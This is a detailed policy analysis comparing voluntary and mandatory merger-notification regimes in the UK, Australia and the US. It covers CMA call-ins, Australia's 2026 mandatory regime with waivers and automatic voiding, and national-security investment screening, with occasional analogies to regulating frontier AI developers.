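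Two recent deals show how the flexible and fixed parts of these rules can lead to different results for similar mergers. S&P Global and Kpler both sell analysis of shipping, and each bought a supplier of the satellite data used to track ships. *UK merger control* (O'Carroll, 2026), a presentation by the CMA's senior director of mergers, explains how the CMA handled the two deals. The CMA established jurisdiction over S&P's purchase of Orbcomm by finding that S&P had over a third of the supply of products that track liquefied natural gas, and then cleared the deal. It couldn't assess Kpler's purchase of Spire because both companies turned out to have UK turnover below £10 million. Kpler's UK turnover was hard to establish. The committee had first heard that it was above the limit, and because Kpler's products are intangible, the CMA had to work out which sales counted as British.

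### What the call-ins found

Chisholm and Heideman found that the authorities dealt with an average of 87 phase 1 cases a year from 2006/07 to 2015/16, of which they had called in 24, or 27 per cent, on their own initiative. Those cases accounted for about a third of the mergers that the authorities blocked or allowed only with remedies.

The called-in cases were also more likely to raise preliminary concerns about harm: 37 per cent did, compared with 28 per cent of notified cases. In the last three years the gap widened, to 48 per cent against 30 per cent.

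The committee had already discarded hundreds of unreported deals that looked harmless and kept the few that didn't, whereas the notified group included cautious companies that only wanted legal certainty. The comparison therefore doesn't show that companies with unreported deals are generally hiding something. Better selection also explains most of the later rise in the share of called-in cases that raised concerns. The number that raised concerns changed little, at 8, 12 and 9 in the last three years, but the total fell from 23 to 13 as staff learned to ask questions before calling a deal in.

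But call-ins produced little measurable benefit. Chisholm and Heideman put the savings to consumers from these cases at about £12 million between 2010/11 and 2015/16, less than 10 per cent of the total for merger control. A few very large cases account for most of the savings in such estimates. Companies generally notify large deals because they are easy to spot, which leaves mostly small ones for the intelligence team to find. The estimate is also rough, since it includes an assumption that 35 per cent of the cases settled or abandoned early would have proved harmful.

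The team was worth more than £12 million. Companies notify their large deals partly because they expect the CMA to find them, so some of the benefit credited to notified cases comes from the threat of a call-in. Chisholm and Heideman compare the team's work to insurance, and argue that without it, harm from unexamined mergers would eventually lead the government to make notification mandatory.

### More briefing papers, fewer interventions

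The CMA now looks at more deals than a decade ago but investigates fewer. The figures below come from O'Carroll and cover years ending in March.

| Year | Deals the committee reviewed | Briefing papers | Deals called in | All phase 1 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | Over 650 | 39 | 13 | 63 |
| 2019/20 | Over 750 | 64 | 15 | 62 |
| 2021/22 | Over 800 | 174 | 14 | 55 |
| 2023/24 | 901 | 185 | 22 | 54 |
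| 2024/25 | 1,018 | 187 | 17 | 41 |
| 2025/26 | 902 | 217 | 14 | 32 |

The biggest change is the growth in briefing papers. Macfarlanes' *The year in UK mergers* says they are increasingly replacing phase 1 reviews. The law firm's review of the previous year says briefing papers more than offset the large rise in cases expected after Brexit.

Briefing papers seem to have changed who files a full notification. Between 2017/18 and 2024/25, 52 per cent of called-in cases raised preliminary concerns, as did about 46 per cent of the rest, up from 28 per cent in the decade Chisholm and Heideman studied. The comparison is approximate because the CMA dates call-ins and decisions differently. The rise is probably because companies with harmless deals now send a five-page briefing paper instead of notifying, so the deals they do notify are more serious. In economic models of voluntary notice, filing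 is a sign that a company fears a challenge. A briefing paper is closer to a sign of confidence, because a company sends one when it thinks it can persuade the CMA not to investigate.

Interventions have fallen sharply. The CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026) shows that in calendar year 2023 the CMA considered 848 mergers, investigated 56 at phase 1 and took 10 of those to phase 2. In 2025 it considered 881, investigated 39 and took 4 to phase 2, where it blocked one. The economics consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026) counted eight significant interventions in 2025, the lowest number in 20 years.

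Compass Lexecon attributes the fall to the CMA's approach rather than to merger activity. It believes that some briefing papers that would once have led to a call-in no longer do. In May 2025 the government told the CMA in a strategic steer to focus on growth and investment. Of the 14 deals called in during 2025/26, only one had raised preliminary concerns by the time O'Carroll presented the figures, although some of the others were still at an early stage.

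A change like this matters more in a voluntary regime than in a mandatory one. An authority that becomes more lenient under mandatory notice still receives every filing and can become stricter again later, but under voluntary notice, companies that expect fewer call-ins have less reason to tell the authority anything. Briefing papers have so far kept information coming in, but companies choose whether to send them and use them to argue against an investigation.

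### Keeping companies apart and undoing deals

When the CMA calls in a completed merger, it normally imposes an interim order at once. The order tells the companies to run their businesses separately, keep key staff and stop sharing confidential information until the investigation ends. O'Carroll records 212 such orders over the 11 years to 2025/26, 185 of them for completed deals. Companies often ask for exceptions because the standard order is broad. The CMA granted 748 exceptions, about three and a half per order.

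Since 2014, the CMA has also been able to tell companies to reverse integration that has already happened, but Chisholm and Heideman found that it had not yet used this power. An interim order therefore mostly preserves whatever the companies have not yet integrated when the CMA issues it.

Facebook's purchase of Giphy, a library of short looping images, shows why that can be too late. Facebook completed the $315 million deal in May 2020 without notifying the CMA, which imposed an interim order the following month. By then Facebook had closed Giphy's small advertising business. In 2021 the CMA fined Facebook £50.5 million for breaching the order, nearly all of it for deliberately failing to report fully on its compliance, and then ordered it to sell Giphy. Facebook, by now renamed Meta, appealed. The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected most of its arguments but sent the case back over a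 procedural fault, and in October 2022 the CMA again ordered a sale. Shutterstock, a picture agency, bought Giphy in 2023 for $53 million.

The order made Meta give up Giphy, so Meta could no longer cut off rival social networks that used Giphy's images. It's less clear that the order restored competition in advertising, which the CMA also wanted to protect, because Giphy's advertising business had closed three years earlier. Meta recovered about a sixth of what it had paid, and other companies may have learned more from that loss than from the fine.

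The Eurotunnel case took just as long. In July 2012 Eurotunnel, which runs the Channel Tunnel, bought three ferries and other assets from SeaFrance, a bankrupt ferry company, and started a service between Dover and Calais with a co-operative of former SeaFrance workers. The Competition Commission feared that Eurotunnel would drive a rival, DFDS, off the route and then raise prices, and in 2013 it barred Eurotunnel from running ferries out of Dover. Eurotunnel and the co-operative went to court, arguing that idle ships and former staff weren't a business, so there had been no merger. The Supreme Court ruled for the CMA in December 2015.

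By then the ferry service had closed. Eurotunnel had given up that summer and leased two of the ships to DFDS, and hundreds of workers lost their jobs amid strikes and blockades at Calais. The order kept the tunnel and the ferries under separate ownership and DFDS stayed on the route, as the authority had wanted. But passengers had one fewer ferry company to choose from, and Eurotunnel had spent three years building a service it had to abandon. An earlier decision would have prevented most of these losses, though it couldn't have revived SeaFrance.

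The UK still regularly undoes mergers. All four of the deals that reached a phase 2 outcome in 2025/26 had already closed. The CMA prohibited Aramark's purchase of the offshore caterer Entier, a decision that is under appeal, and confirmed its objection to Spreadex's purchase of Sporting Index after reconsidering the case. It made the logistics company GXO sell part of Wincanton, the rival it had bought. It cleared only the fourth deal, a merger of used-car auctioneers, unconditionally, because the target would probably have left the market anyway.

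### Why the government kept voluntary filing

The government considered mandatory notice in 2011. One option would have covered any deal in which the target had UK turnover above £5 million and the buyer above £10 million. According to Chisholm and Heideman, officials estimated that keeping the voluntary system would save about £80 million a year, even after allowing for the extra harmful mergers that mandatory notice would catch. Consultants' surveys suggested that about 3 per cent (2007) and 9 per cent (2011) of uninvestigated completed deals would have raised concerns. The government accepted that some harmful deals would escape review, but in 2012 it decided to keep the voluntary system because it gave more weight to the lower burden on business and the regime's wider reach.

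The £80 million estimate depends heavily on where that threshold was set. To cover the very small deals that a voluntary regime can reach, a mandatory regime would need thresholds so low that thousands of harmless companies would have to file. The estimate is therefore of little use in judging a rule aimed at a handful of large companies.

Parliament has since adopted a rule of that kind in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, meaning roughly that it has entrenched power there. A designated company must report an acquisition to the CMA before completing it if the purchase is worth at least £25 million and takes the company's stake in a business with UK links past 15, 25 or 50 per cent. Once the CMA has accepted the report as complete, the company must wait five working days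 before closing the deal. Apple and Google came under the duty in 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK competition update*.

The reason for treating these companies differently goes back to a 2019 review for the government led by the economist Jason Furman. It found that the five largest technology companies had made over 400 acquisitions in ten years, and that authorities had scrutinised few of them and blocked none. Many of the targets were young businesses with little revenue, so size tests missed them. An authority that relies on the news can also miss such a purchase, or find it only after the buyer has absorbed the team and shut down the product, as Facebook did with Giphy's advertising.

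The report is much lighter than a full merger filing, and the CMA doesn't have to approve the deal. It has a few days before the deal closes to decide whether to call it in and whether to impose an interim order. Only designated companies have to report. Frontier AI developers are a similarly small and identifiable group, so a duty on named companies could work for them too, if the authority adds newcomers to the list quickly enough.

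### Reform, and the complaint about risk

The changes of 2025 and 2026 leave filing voluntary for everyone else. The CMA now aims to finish pre-filing discussions within 40 working days and to clear simple cases within 25, and O'Carroll reports that it met both targets in every case they covered. It has also become more willing to accept remedies that restrict a company's behaviour instead of requiring it to sell assets.

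For mergers in global markets, the CMA may now "wait and see" whether foreign authorities solve the problem, as it did in two cases in 2025/26. Companies still risk a later UK review, as the airline group IAG found with its plan to buy Air Europa. The CMA held back at first, expecting that any concessions made to the European Commission would also cover the UK, and called the deal in when it learned that they wouldn't.

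Other changes need legislation. In January 2026 ministers published a consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, which proposed replacing the open-ended approach to share of supply and material influence with fixed lists of criteria, so that companies could be more certain which mergers the CMA can investigate. Committees of the CMA's board would take phase 2 decisions instead of the independent groups, and companies would have 20 working days instead of 10 to agree remedies after phase 1.

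The CMA supports most of the proposals. Which? (2026), a consumer organisation, found too little evidence for several of them and doubted that they would fundamentally improve the regime. In May the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, included a Competition Reform Bill to carry the proposals forward, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*. Keir Starmer's government has since left office, and in late October officials were still analysing the responses.

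Fixed lists would partly answer an old complaint about the UK system, which is that companies take a risk if they choose not to file. They may receive an enquiry letter weeks after closing, have to halt the integration they have paid for and end up selling what they bought at a loss. On this view, cautious companies will file anyway, and the ones that suffer will be those with poor legal advice.

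The usual reply is that the risk is deliberate. If companies could safely ignore the regime, those with harmful deals would do so, and the government would have to make everyone file. A company that wants certainty can also get it by notifying before it closes the deal.

Most companies face little risk of a call-in. The CMA called in 14 of the 902 deals that its committee reviewed in 2025/26. A "no further questions" letter offers no legal protection, but in practice the CMA rarely calls in a deal after sending one. O'Carroll counts seven such cases over nine years, during which companies sent the CMA 1,116 briefing papers.

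## Replacing a voluntary regime: Australia's change to mandatory notice

Until the end of 2025, companies in Australia, like those in the UK, could choose whether to report a merger. But the ACCC had much weaker powers than the CMA over unreported deals, and this discredited the old system as much as voluntary filing itself did.

### What the ACCC could do about an unreported deal

Section 50 of the Competition and Consumer Act prohibits acquisitions that are likely to substantially lessen competition. Under the old system, a company that wanted to know whether the ACCC would challenge its deal could ask for an informal review, which had no basis in legislation. A favourable answer meant only that the ACCC didn't intend to go to court on the facts it had at the time. According to *Merger Reform* (2024), the Australian Treasury's impact analysis behind the new law, 99 per cent of the mergers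 that reached the ACCC in 2022–23 went through informal review. The review was free, and over five years the ACCC dealt with 93 per cent of these cases confidentially, in a little over three weeks on average.

If the ACCC objected and the company refused to drop its deal, the ACCC had to sue in the Federal Court. In the UK the CMA can prohibit a merger itself, and a company that disagrees has to appeal. The ACCC carried the burden of proof, under rules of evidence that suit past events better than forecasts. It also needed an injunction to keep a deal from closing. Treasury found that the court had heard only three merger cases in 15 years. They lasted 316 days on average, including appeals. A case typically cost the ACCC more than A$5 million and the companies about A$11 million.

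The ACCC had the same options when it discovered a completed deal that nobody had reported. In February 2015 it received complaints that Primary Health Care had bought the pathology business of Healthscope, which left Queensland with two major full-service providers. The ACCC took until June 2016 to secure a promise to sell the business.

Even companies that notified the ACCC had no duty to wait for it to finish its review before closing a deal. The ACCC cited three cases in which companies closed early or threatened to. One was the logistics company Qube's purchase of a grain terminal in Newcastle in 2021.

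### The evidence for change

In *Evidence backs case for critical merger law reform*, the ACCC argued that it never heard about most mergers. It compared the roughly 330 it saw each year with a new estimate of 1,000 to 1,500. The estimate came from a Treasury database that identifies mergers by tracking workers' movement between businesses. The largest 1 per cent of businesses made about half of the mergers.

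This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a voluntary regime is meant to leave harmless deals unreported. The more serious concern was that the ACCC might be seeing the wrong deals. Treasurer Jim Chalmers raised this when he announced the reform in April 2024, saying "We don't know whether these are the right 330" (quoted in Business News, *Mergers reform to increase deal scrutiny*, 2024).

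Of the 366 mergers that the ACCC considered in 2022–23, it learned of 186 only because the Foreign Investment Review Board, which screens foreign purchases, referred them, so companies can have reported at most 49 per cent directly. Companies had directly reported 64 per cent of the deals from 1996 to 2002 in Choe and Shekhar's share-price study. The lower share in 2022–23 fits the ACCC's complaint that companies had become less forthcoming, although a company that expects the Board to refer its deal has little reason to notify the ACCC itself.

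The best evidence came from individual cases. Petstock, Australia's second-largest chain of specialist pet shops, made many acquisitions between 2017 and 2022 without telling the ACCC. The ACCC found out only when the supermarket company Woolworths proposed to buy 55 per cent of Petstock. The ACCC had significant concerns about four of the deals, which involved more than 50 shops, and in December 2023 accepted Petstock's offer to sell stores.

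The ACCC listed six such examples over eight years, some involving several deals. Treasury inferred that at least one merger that mattered went unreported each year. It also calculated that a case like Petstock could cost consumers between A$370 million and A$1.8 billion. That would require prices to rise by 5 to 10 per cent across the whole A$3.7 billion pet market, which is implausible for four deals involving about 50 shops.

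When companies did notify the ACCC, it could not prescribe what their informal filings contained. It complained that they supplied evidence selectively and produced more later, sometimes only in court.

Another of Treasury's examples is Caltex's 2017 takeover of 46 petrol stations run by Milemaker. Prices nearby then rose by about 0.8 cents a litre, which cost motorists around A$6 million a year. But the ACCC had reviewed the deal and let it through, so a duty to notify wouldn't have changed the outcome, though better evidence might have.

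### Objections, and the options the government dropped

At first, in November 2023, Treasury doubted the ACCC's claim that companies were wilfully failing to notify it of mergers (Read 2023, *Treasury casts doubt on ACCC claims about bad behaviour in mergers*). Lawyers also questioned the deals the ACCC gave as examples. Chambers' *Submission on Australia's merger rules and processes* argued that the merging companies might dispute whether those deals had broken the law, and suggested that mandatory codes might better address the ACCC's concerns about digital platforms. It also criticised the ACCC for seeking mandatory notice without proposing a workable threshold. Some businesses valued the voluntary system because it was flexible, free and confidential, although the Business Council of Australia also disliked its lack of time limits.

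The sharpest dispute was over the burden of proof. The ACCC wanted a merger to go ahead only if the companies satisfied it that no substantial harm to competition was likely. The Law Council of Australia replied that this made no sense when the vast majority of mergers raise no concern. The Tech Council added that companies in new markets would find it hard to prove a negative about an uncertain future, and that they lacked the ACCC's power to obtain evidence from others.

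The government adopted mandatory notice but rejected the ACCC's preferred test. The ACCC now decides cases itself, but must clear a merger unless it is satisfied that the merger is likely to harm competition substantially. Treasury estimated that the new system would cost business A$10.8 million a year more than the old one. It estimated that the ACCC's preferred test would have added A$83.7 million a year, and that mandatory notice with the courts still deciding cases would have added A$22.1 million.

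The government also considered keeping notice voluntary. One option in its 2023 consultation combined voluntary filing with a call-in power, according to A&O Shearman's *Australian merger control reform proposals set to affect deal making*. Treasury later rejected voluntary clearance because it might not bring in unreported deals and would give companies little reason to cooperate, especially if the ACCC still had to go to court to stop a deal. Treasury thought more intelligence work would help only marginally, since the ACCC already looked for unreported deals and would still need an injunction when it found one.

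These objections depend heavily on the role of the courts, so they apply much less to a regulator that can freeze a deal and prohibit it by its own decision, as the CMA can. Australia went straight from a voluntary regime with weak powers to a mandatory one with strong powers, so its experience provides little evidence about whether voluntary notice with strong powers would have worked.

The ACCC had also wanted the power to call in deals below the new thresholds, according to Mallesons' *ACCC merger reform proposals*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australian merger reform proposal 2024* (2024) reports that the government's April 2024 plan left this power out. Instead, a minister can require notice of particular kinds of high-risk deal without lowering the thresholds for other deals. The ACCC can still investigate smaller deals under other parts of the Act.

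Treasury argued that, at 300 notifications a year, the reform would cover its extra cost by preventing just one more merger that raised prices by 5 per cent for a year in a A$200 million market. But this result is very sensitive to the number of notifications. At 500 a year, Treasury put the total cost to business at A$267 million instead of A$171 million, and the reform would have to prevent about 11 such mergers a year to cover its extra cost.

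### The rules since January 2026

Parliament passed the law on 28 November 2024, according to Treasury (2026). Companies could use the new procedure voluntarily from 1 July 2025, and it became compulsory on 1 January 2026.

The main thresholds are based on turnover and deal value, which companies can calculate. When the regime began, companies had to notify a deal if their combined Australian turnover was at least A$200 million and either the target's turnover was at least A$50 million or the deal was worth at least A$250 million worldwide. A buyer with turnover of at least A$500 million also had to notify when it bought a business with turnover of at least A$10 million. Purchases over the previous three years can be counted together, so a company can't avoid the duty by buying a chain a few shops at a time, as Petstock did. During the voluntary phase, the government decided to widen the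 exemptions for low-risk deals (Treasury, *Refinements to exemptions proposed for new merger regime*, 2025). It also added thresholds for buying assets and for gaining control of a company, but delayed them until 1 April 2026 to give businesses time to prepare (Treasury, *Mergers and acquisitions*).

The regime is suspensory, so companies must wait for clearance before merging. Phase 1 takes 15 to 30 business days, and an in-depth phase 2 review can take up to 90 more. Companies can then ask the ACCC to approve a harmful merger on the grounds that its public benefits outweigh the harm, or take the decision to the Australian Competition Tribunal, which must rely mostly on the evidence the ACCC had.

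Companies now pay for the review. Treasury expected the fee to be between A$50,000 and A$100,000 for most mergers, with an exemption for small businesses. It also estimated that a simple notification would cost about A$68,000 to prepare, up from A$38,000, and a complex one about A$1.2 million, up from A$490,000.

The mandatory regime replaces mostly confidential reviews with a public register. The ACCC usually lists a notified deal within one business day and publishes its reasons within a day of deciding, according to the ACCC's *About this register*. Under the informal system, it made about 10 per cent of its reviews public and gave reasons in 2 per cent.

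A company can apply for a notification waiver which, if granted, removes the duty to notify the ACCC of a particular deal. The ACCC must decide on the application within 25 business days. Like the UK's briefing paper, the waiver is meant as a quick route for harmless cases.

### Automatic voiding

A company that breaks the rules can be fined A$50 million or three times what it gained, whichever is greater. If a court can't calculate the gain, 30 per cent of the company's turnover during the breach replaces the figure of three times the gain. The harshest consequence is that a notifiable deal completed without clearance or a waiver is automatically void, with no decision needed from the ACCC or a court (Flack and Noble, 2025, *A new year, a new Australian merger control regime*).

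Voiding a purchase that wasn't notified overcomes the weakness of capped fines, because it puts the whole purchase at risk, whatever its size. The threat also affects the seller, who can't be sure the sale will stand if the buyer has failed to file.

But this rule treats a company that misread a threshold on a harmless deal the same as one that concealed a harmful deal. It could also leave lenders, employees and later buyers unsure who owns a business, perhaps years after the sale. And voiding a contract doesn't reverse everything done under it. If a licence for an AI model's weights were void, the buyer would still have a copy.

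In October 2025 the government said it would reconsider voiding while seeking to "preserve the incentives for parties to notify proposed mergers", according to Ashurst. MinterEllison's *Six months in* (2026) reports that amendments on voiding and on the rules about control were before Parliament by July 2026. The government could keep the incentive by letting a court decide whether to void a deal, or by letting companies correct an honest mistake by filing late. Either change would make voiding less certain, so deterrence would depend more on the fine.

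### The first six months

The ACCC received 50 notifications and 108 waiver applications from January to March 2026, according to *ACCC happy with mergers performance* (Crisp, 2026). From April to June it received 95 notifications and 178 waiver applications, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Australian Competition Law's *ACCC publishes FY25/26 data on the new merger control regime* gives figures for the whole financial year, which include 13 notifications that companies made voluntarily in 2025. The first row of the table excludes those 13.

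| | Official forecast | Result to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full notifications | 300 to 500 a year | 145 in six months |
| Waiver applications | 50 in six months | 286 in six months |
| Cases sent to phase 2 | 15 a year | 6 |
| Decisions within 20 business days | 80 to 90% | 92% |

Treasury's forecast for full notifications was about right. Companies filed them at an annual rate of 290 over the first six months and 380 in the second quarter. The forecast for waivers, which Corrs' *Australia's new merger control regime* (2026) attributes to Treasury, was far too low, as companies filed almost six times as many applications as expected.

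In September 2026 an ACCC official put the six-month total at nearly 450 filings, compared with about 330 a year under the informal system (Sinha, 2026, *Australia's new merger regime saw 450 filings in first six months*). That total seems to include the 13 voluntary notifications from 2025. It also counts a deal twice if the ACCC refused a waiver and the companies then notified. Neither correction would change the total much, since the ACCC refused only 14 waivers in the period.

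Filings rose by 73 per cent between the first quarter and the second. JWS's *The Lookback* (2026) links the increase to the thresholds that took effect in April. MinterEllison's *Chaos or calm* notes that many companies closing deals in 2026 had obtained clearance under the old rules, so the first quarter was probably also unusually quiet. The second quarter may therefore be a better guide to future numbers. At that pace the ACCC would receive nearly 1,100 filings a year, not far short of Treasury's estimate of the number of mergers in the whole economy. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because companies must also file for some purchases of land and minority stakes that Treasury's data didn't fully cover.

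The ACCC has kept to its timetable. It approved 115 notified deals in phase 1, and the slowest phase 1 review took 39 days. But the 92 per cent figure combines waiver applications with full notifications, which take longer. In the first 100 days, the ACCC decided 95 per cent of waiver applications within 20 business days but only 78 per cent of notifications, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Assessing the first 100 days of Australia's new merger regime* (2026).

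The official review period also starts late, because companies may spend weeks or months in discussions with the ACCC before they file, according to Mallesons' *Merger reform one quarter in*. Corrs puts a typical phase 1 clearance at six to ten weeks, including these discussions and a two-week wait after the decision. The old informal review took about three weeks for most deals, so the new regime is faster for a harmless deal only if the company can get a waiver.

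### Over-capture and what waivers do about it

Corrs treats the large share of waiver applications, around 60 per cent of filings by May, as a measure of over-capture. This measure is rough. Some companies apply because they aren't sure they have to notify, so the applications probably include deals below the thresholds, but most of the deals that went through full notification turned out to be harmless too.

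Outcomes are a better guide. JWS counts 247 waiver decisions by the end of June, including 14 refusals, so the ACCC must have granted about 94 per cent. About 5 per cent of the notified deals that had finished phase 1 went to phase 2. Across both routes, fewer than one deal in 50 needed an in-depth review. Some of the rest may have been worth a short look. But Gilbert + Tobin reports that pubs, vets and car dealers feature heavily among the waivers, and a better threshold could surely have left out many of those.

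Waivers reduce the burden of over-capture, but not the number of harmless deals captured. A company with a harmless deal typically gets an answer in 12 or 13 business days, and Corrs reports that some answers took as few as four, so the company avoids most of the delay of a full review. But it still has to hire advisers, apply and wait, and the ACCC still has to read the application and publish a decision. The number of applications already seems to be slowing the process. Gilbert + Tobin found that recent waivers were taking closer to 15 days.

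Another drawback of waivers is that the ACCC lists an application on its register only after deciding it, so a rival or customer who knows something damaging about the deal may hear of it too late to tell the regulator. Chisholm and Heideman worried about the same problem with British briefing papers. In Australia it now affects about two-thirds of filings, even though the new regime was supposed to be more open.

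The waiver route is probably the most useful part of the Australian design for other regulators to copy. A numerical threshold will always catch some harmless cases, and a waiver lets officials use their judgement to release them quickly. The government can also use the record of waiver decisions to see which harmless deals the thresholds catch and write better exemptions.

### Whether the ACCC now catches deals it used to miss

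*The Lookback* (Katdare, Zotova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ACCC blocked its first deal under the new regime around the end of June 2026. It refused to let the supermarket company Coles acquire a supermarket and liquor site in Kalgoorlie, a mining city in Western Australia, according to *ACCC Issues Phase 2 Determination On Coles' Acquisition Of Supermarket, Liquor Site* (dpa-AFX, 2026). The ACCC's new power to decide mergers itself made a difference here, because under the old system it would have had to persuade a judge to stop the purchase, which might have cost it millions of dollars over a single site.

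The duty to notify is harder to credit, because Coles might have told the ACCC about the deal anyway, or the ACCC might have read about it in the local press. The same is true of the other five deals in phase 2, including the fuel company Ampol's purchase of its rival EG. To show that mandatory notice had uncovered a harmful deal, someone would have to show that the companies would otherwise have kept quiet and that the ACCC wouldn't have found out in time.

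There is also no baseline for comparison. Treasury's estimate of at least one important unreported merger a year is based on a handful of cases that the ACCC discovered, and nobody knows how many it missed. If the true number was only one or two a year, six months is too short for any improvement to show. Companies may also have stopped proposing harmful deals, and those that ignore the new duty won't appear in the ACCC's figures.

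The worker database could help fill this gap. The ACCC could compare the mergers it detects from staff movements with those on its register, then examine a sample of those missing from the register. Treasury expects the ACCC to use data in this way and to study the effects of completed mergers. The law also requires a review of the whole system, including the thresholds, after three years, and Ashurst dates that review to January 2029.

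## Combining mandatory filing with a call-in power

Australia made companies report large deals but didn't give the ACCC the power it wanted to call in smaller ones. Several other governments require companies to report certain deals and let the authority call in many of the rest. In Gonzalez and Benitez's model, such a mixture is the better choice when the law caps fines. The fullest records of such combined systems come from national security screening of investments. Like AI regulators, the officials who screen investments worry about a few dangerous cases and about technology that nobody can take back once it is transferred.

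### The UK's National Security and Investment Act

British companies can choose whether to report a merger to the CMA, but for national security the UK has a mixed system. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since January 2022, requires anyone gaining control of a company in one of 17 listed sectors to notify the government and wait for approval. The sectors include defence, energy, data infrastructure and artificial intelligence. The duty applies to both British and foreign buyers.

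Parliament tied the duty to notify to measurable thresholds. A buyer must notify when its share of a company's stock or votes rises above 25 or 50 per cent or reaches 75 per cent, or when it gains enough votes to pass or block a class of company resolution. The call-in power is much wider, because it applies in every sector and covers smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence over the company's policy.

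Ministers can also call in the acquisition of assets, which include source code, algorithms and software. Under the Act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, or to use it more than before. A business that licensed an AI model's weights for use in Britain would probably meet this test, so ministers could call in the licence even though nobody had a duty to report it. They could also extend that duty to assets by regulation, but so far it covers only acquisitions of companies and other organisations. The Act doesn't reach training runs, because a developer that trains its own model isn't acquiring anything from anyone.

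Ministers can call in a deal only if they reasonably suspect that it has created or may create a risk to national security. They must first publish a statement of how they expect to use the power and take it into account, but the statement doesn't limit what they can call in. They must call in a completed deal within six months of learning of it and within five years of its completion. The five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer was required to file and didn't.

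As in Australia, a deal that needed approval and went ahead without it is void, but British ministers can validate it afterwards, which means treating it as if they had approved it. Once they learn of such a deal, they have six months to either validate it or call it in. Anyone materially affected, such as a lender or a later buyer, can apply for validation, and ministers must respond within 30 working days of accepting the application. A company that makes an honest mistake over a harmless deal therefore only has to file late, while a harmful deal that a company concealed stays at risk indefinitely. This avoids the main weakness of Australia's automatic voiding. It also gives companies a reason to report a missed filing, because they have to show that they own a business before they can sell it or borrow against it.

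### What the British filings show

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026), up from 906 two years earlier. Of these, 1,135 were mandatory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were late applications for validation. The table shows what happened to the deals. Its figures for reviews and call-ins come from Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*, and its split of final orders, which block a deal or attach conditions to it, comes from A&O Shearman's *Business as usual*.

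| | Deals reviewed on notification | Called in | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified | 1,220 | 54 | 6 |
| Not notified | None | 6 | 3 |

Only one of the nine orders blocked a deal outright. Companies abandoned another four deals after the government called them in.

The three final orders on unreported deals are good evidence for keeping a call-in power alongside a duty to file. Unreported deals made up a tenth of the year's call-ins but a third of its final orders. Chisholm and Heideman found that call-ins also accounted for about a third of the CMA's interventions in mergers, although the CMA had no mandatory list to catch the obvious cases. But one year's figures are a weak basis for comparison. The number of final orders went from 15 to 5 to 17 to 9 over four years, and some of the latest nine may concern deals called in the year before.

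Most of the problems don't come from the sectors and buyers that account for most of the filings. Defence accounted for 58 per cent of notifications and advanced materials for under 20 per cent, but advanced materials featured in five of the nine orders. Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *It's that time of the year again*, report that buyers associated with China made up 2 per cent of accepted notifications but 30 per cent of call-ins and three of the nine orders.

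Exempting British buyers would have reduced over-capture by sparing most companies from having to file, but it would have risked missing perhaps half of the deals that needed conditions. British buyers were involved in 72 per cent of accepted notifications and in five of the nine orders. Some of those five deals also had foreign buyers, so an exemption wouldn't necessarily have missed all of them.

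The growing number of filings has slowed the system. The government has 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in, but this period starts only when officials accept the filing as complete. In 2025/26 they took a median of 11 working days to accept a mandatory filing, up from seven the year before. The day after publishing these figures, the government dropped its target of accepting filings within five days. It met the 30-day limit in every case, but took 29 days on average to call in a mandatory filing. A company can therefore wait about eight weeks to learn whether a detailed review will follow.

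According to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026), some companies file voluntarily because they expect the government to call them in anyway, and others file to remove the risk of a call-in over the next five years. A voluntary filing starts the same 30-day period as a mandatory one.

The government has never fined a company for missing a mandatory filing, although the maximum fine is £10 million or 5 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. In 2025/26 it identified 42 possible offences, down from 60 the year before, and in each case accepted assurances that the company had taken steps to avoid a repeat. It also received 42 late applications for validation, so the two figures may largely describe the same deals. If so, companies reported most of the missed filings themselves. Leniency probably encourages them to do so, but it leaves voiding the deal as the only real penalty.

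### Keeping the AI category up to date

The AI category in the British list dates from 2021. It covers companies that research or develop AI for advanced robotics, cyber security, or identifying or tracking objects, people or events. Ministers can change the list by regulation, without a new Act. As of March 2026 they hadn't updated it since it took effect, although AI had changed more in that time than any other sector on the list.

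In its consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK Government promised to limit mandatory notification for AI to acquisitions of companies that create or modify AI systems. Acquisitions of companies that only use AI would, in most cases, no longer require notification. Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, and others for an exemption for minor technical changes. The government agreed to exclude some routine modifications and testing but didn't include a compute threshold among its planned changes.

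The new definitions may not reduce the number of filings much. The government estimated that its proposals for all sectors together would result in anywhere from 10 fewer to 35 more notifications a year, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). In July 2026 the government still intended to bring the changes before Parliament. In the meantime it can call in an AI deal that the old definition misses, so an outdated list does less damage than it would in a purely mandatory regime. The call-in power doesn't help companies that have to file because the definition is too broad.

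### The American committee and its search for unreported deals

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) brings together the Treasury, the Defense Department and other agencies to review foreign investments for risks to national security. President Ford set it up in 1975, and for more than 40 years companies chose whether to file. They had good reason to file, because the president can block a deal or, after completion, order the buyer to sell. If CFIUS clears a deal, the companies get a "safe harbor", which means CFIUS won't review the deal again unless they misled it or broke a condition.

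In 2018 Congress added a duty to file for a small group of deals, partly out of concern about Chinese investment in young technology companies. After a pilot programme, the full rules took effect in February 2020. Foreign investors must report certain investments in businesses that make or develop critical technologies. They must also report some deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer and the target company works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Filing remains voluntary for all other deals.

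Companies can submit a full notice, which leads to a 45-day review and sometimes a 45-day investigation, or a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. Declarations are a quick way to sort deals. In 2025 CFIUS assessed 140 declarations, cleared 92 and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. The companies said that only 51 of the 140 were mandatory, so most of those that filed declarations were not required to file at all. CFIUS also received 207 full notices, though these include deals that companies withdrew and filed again.

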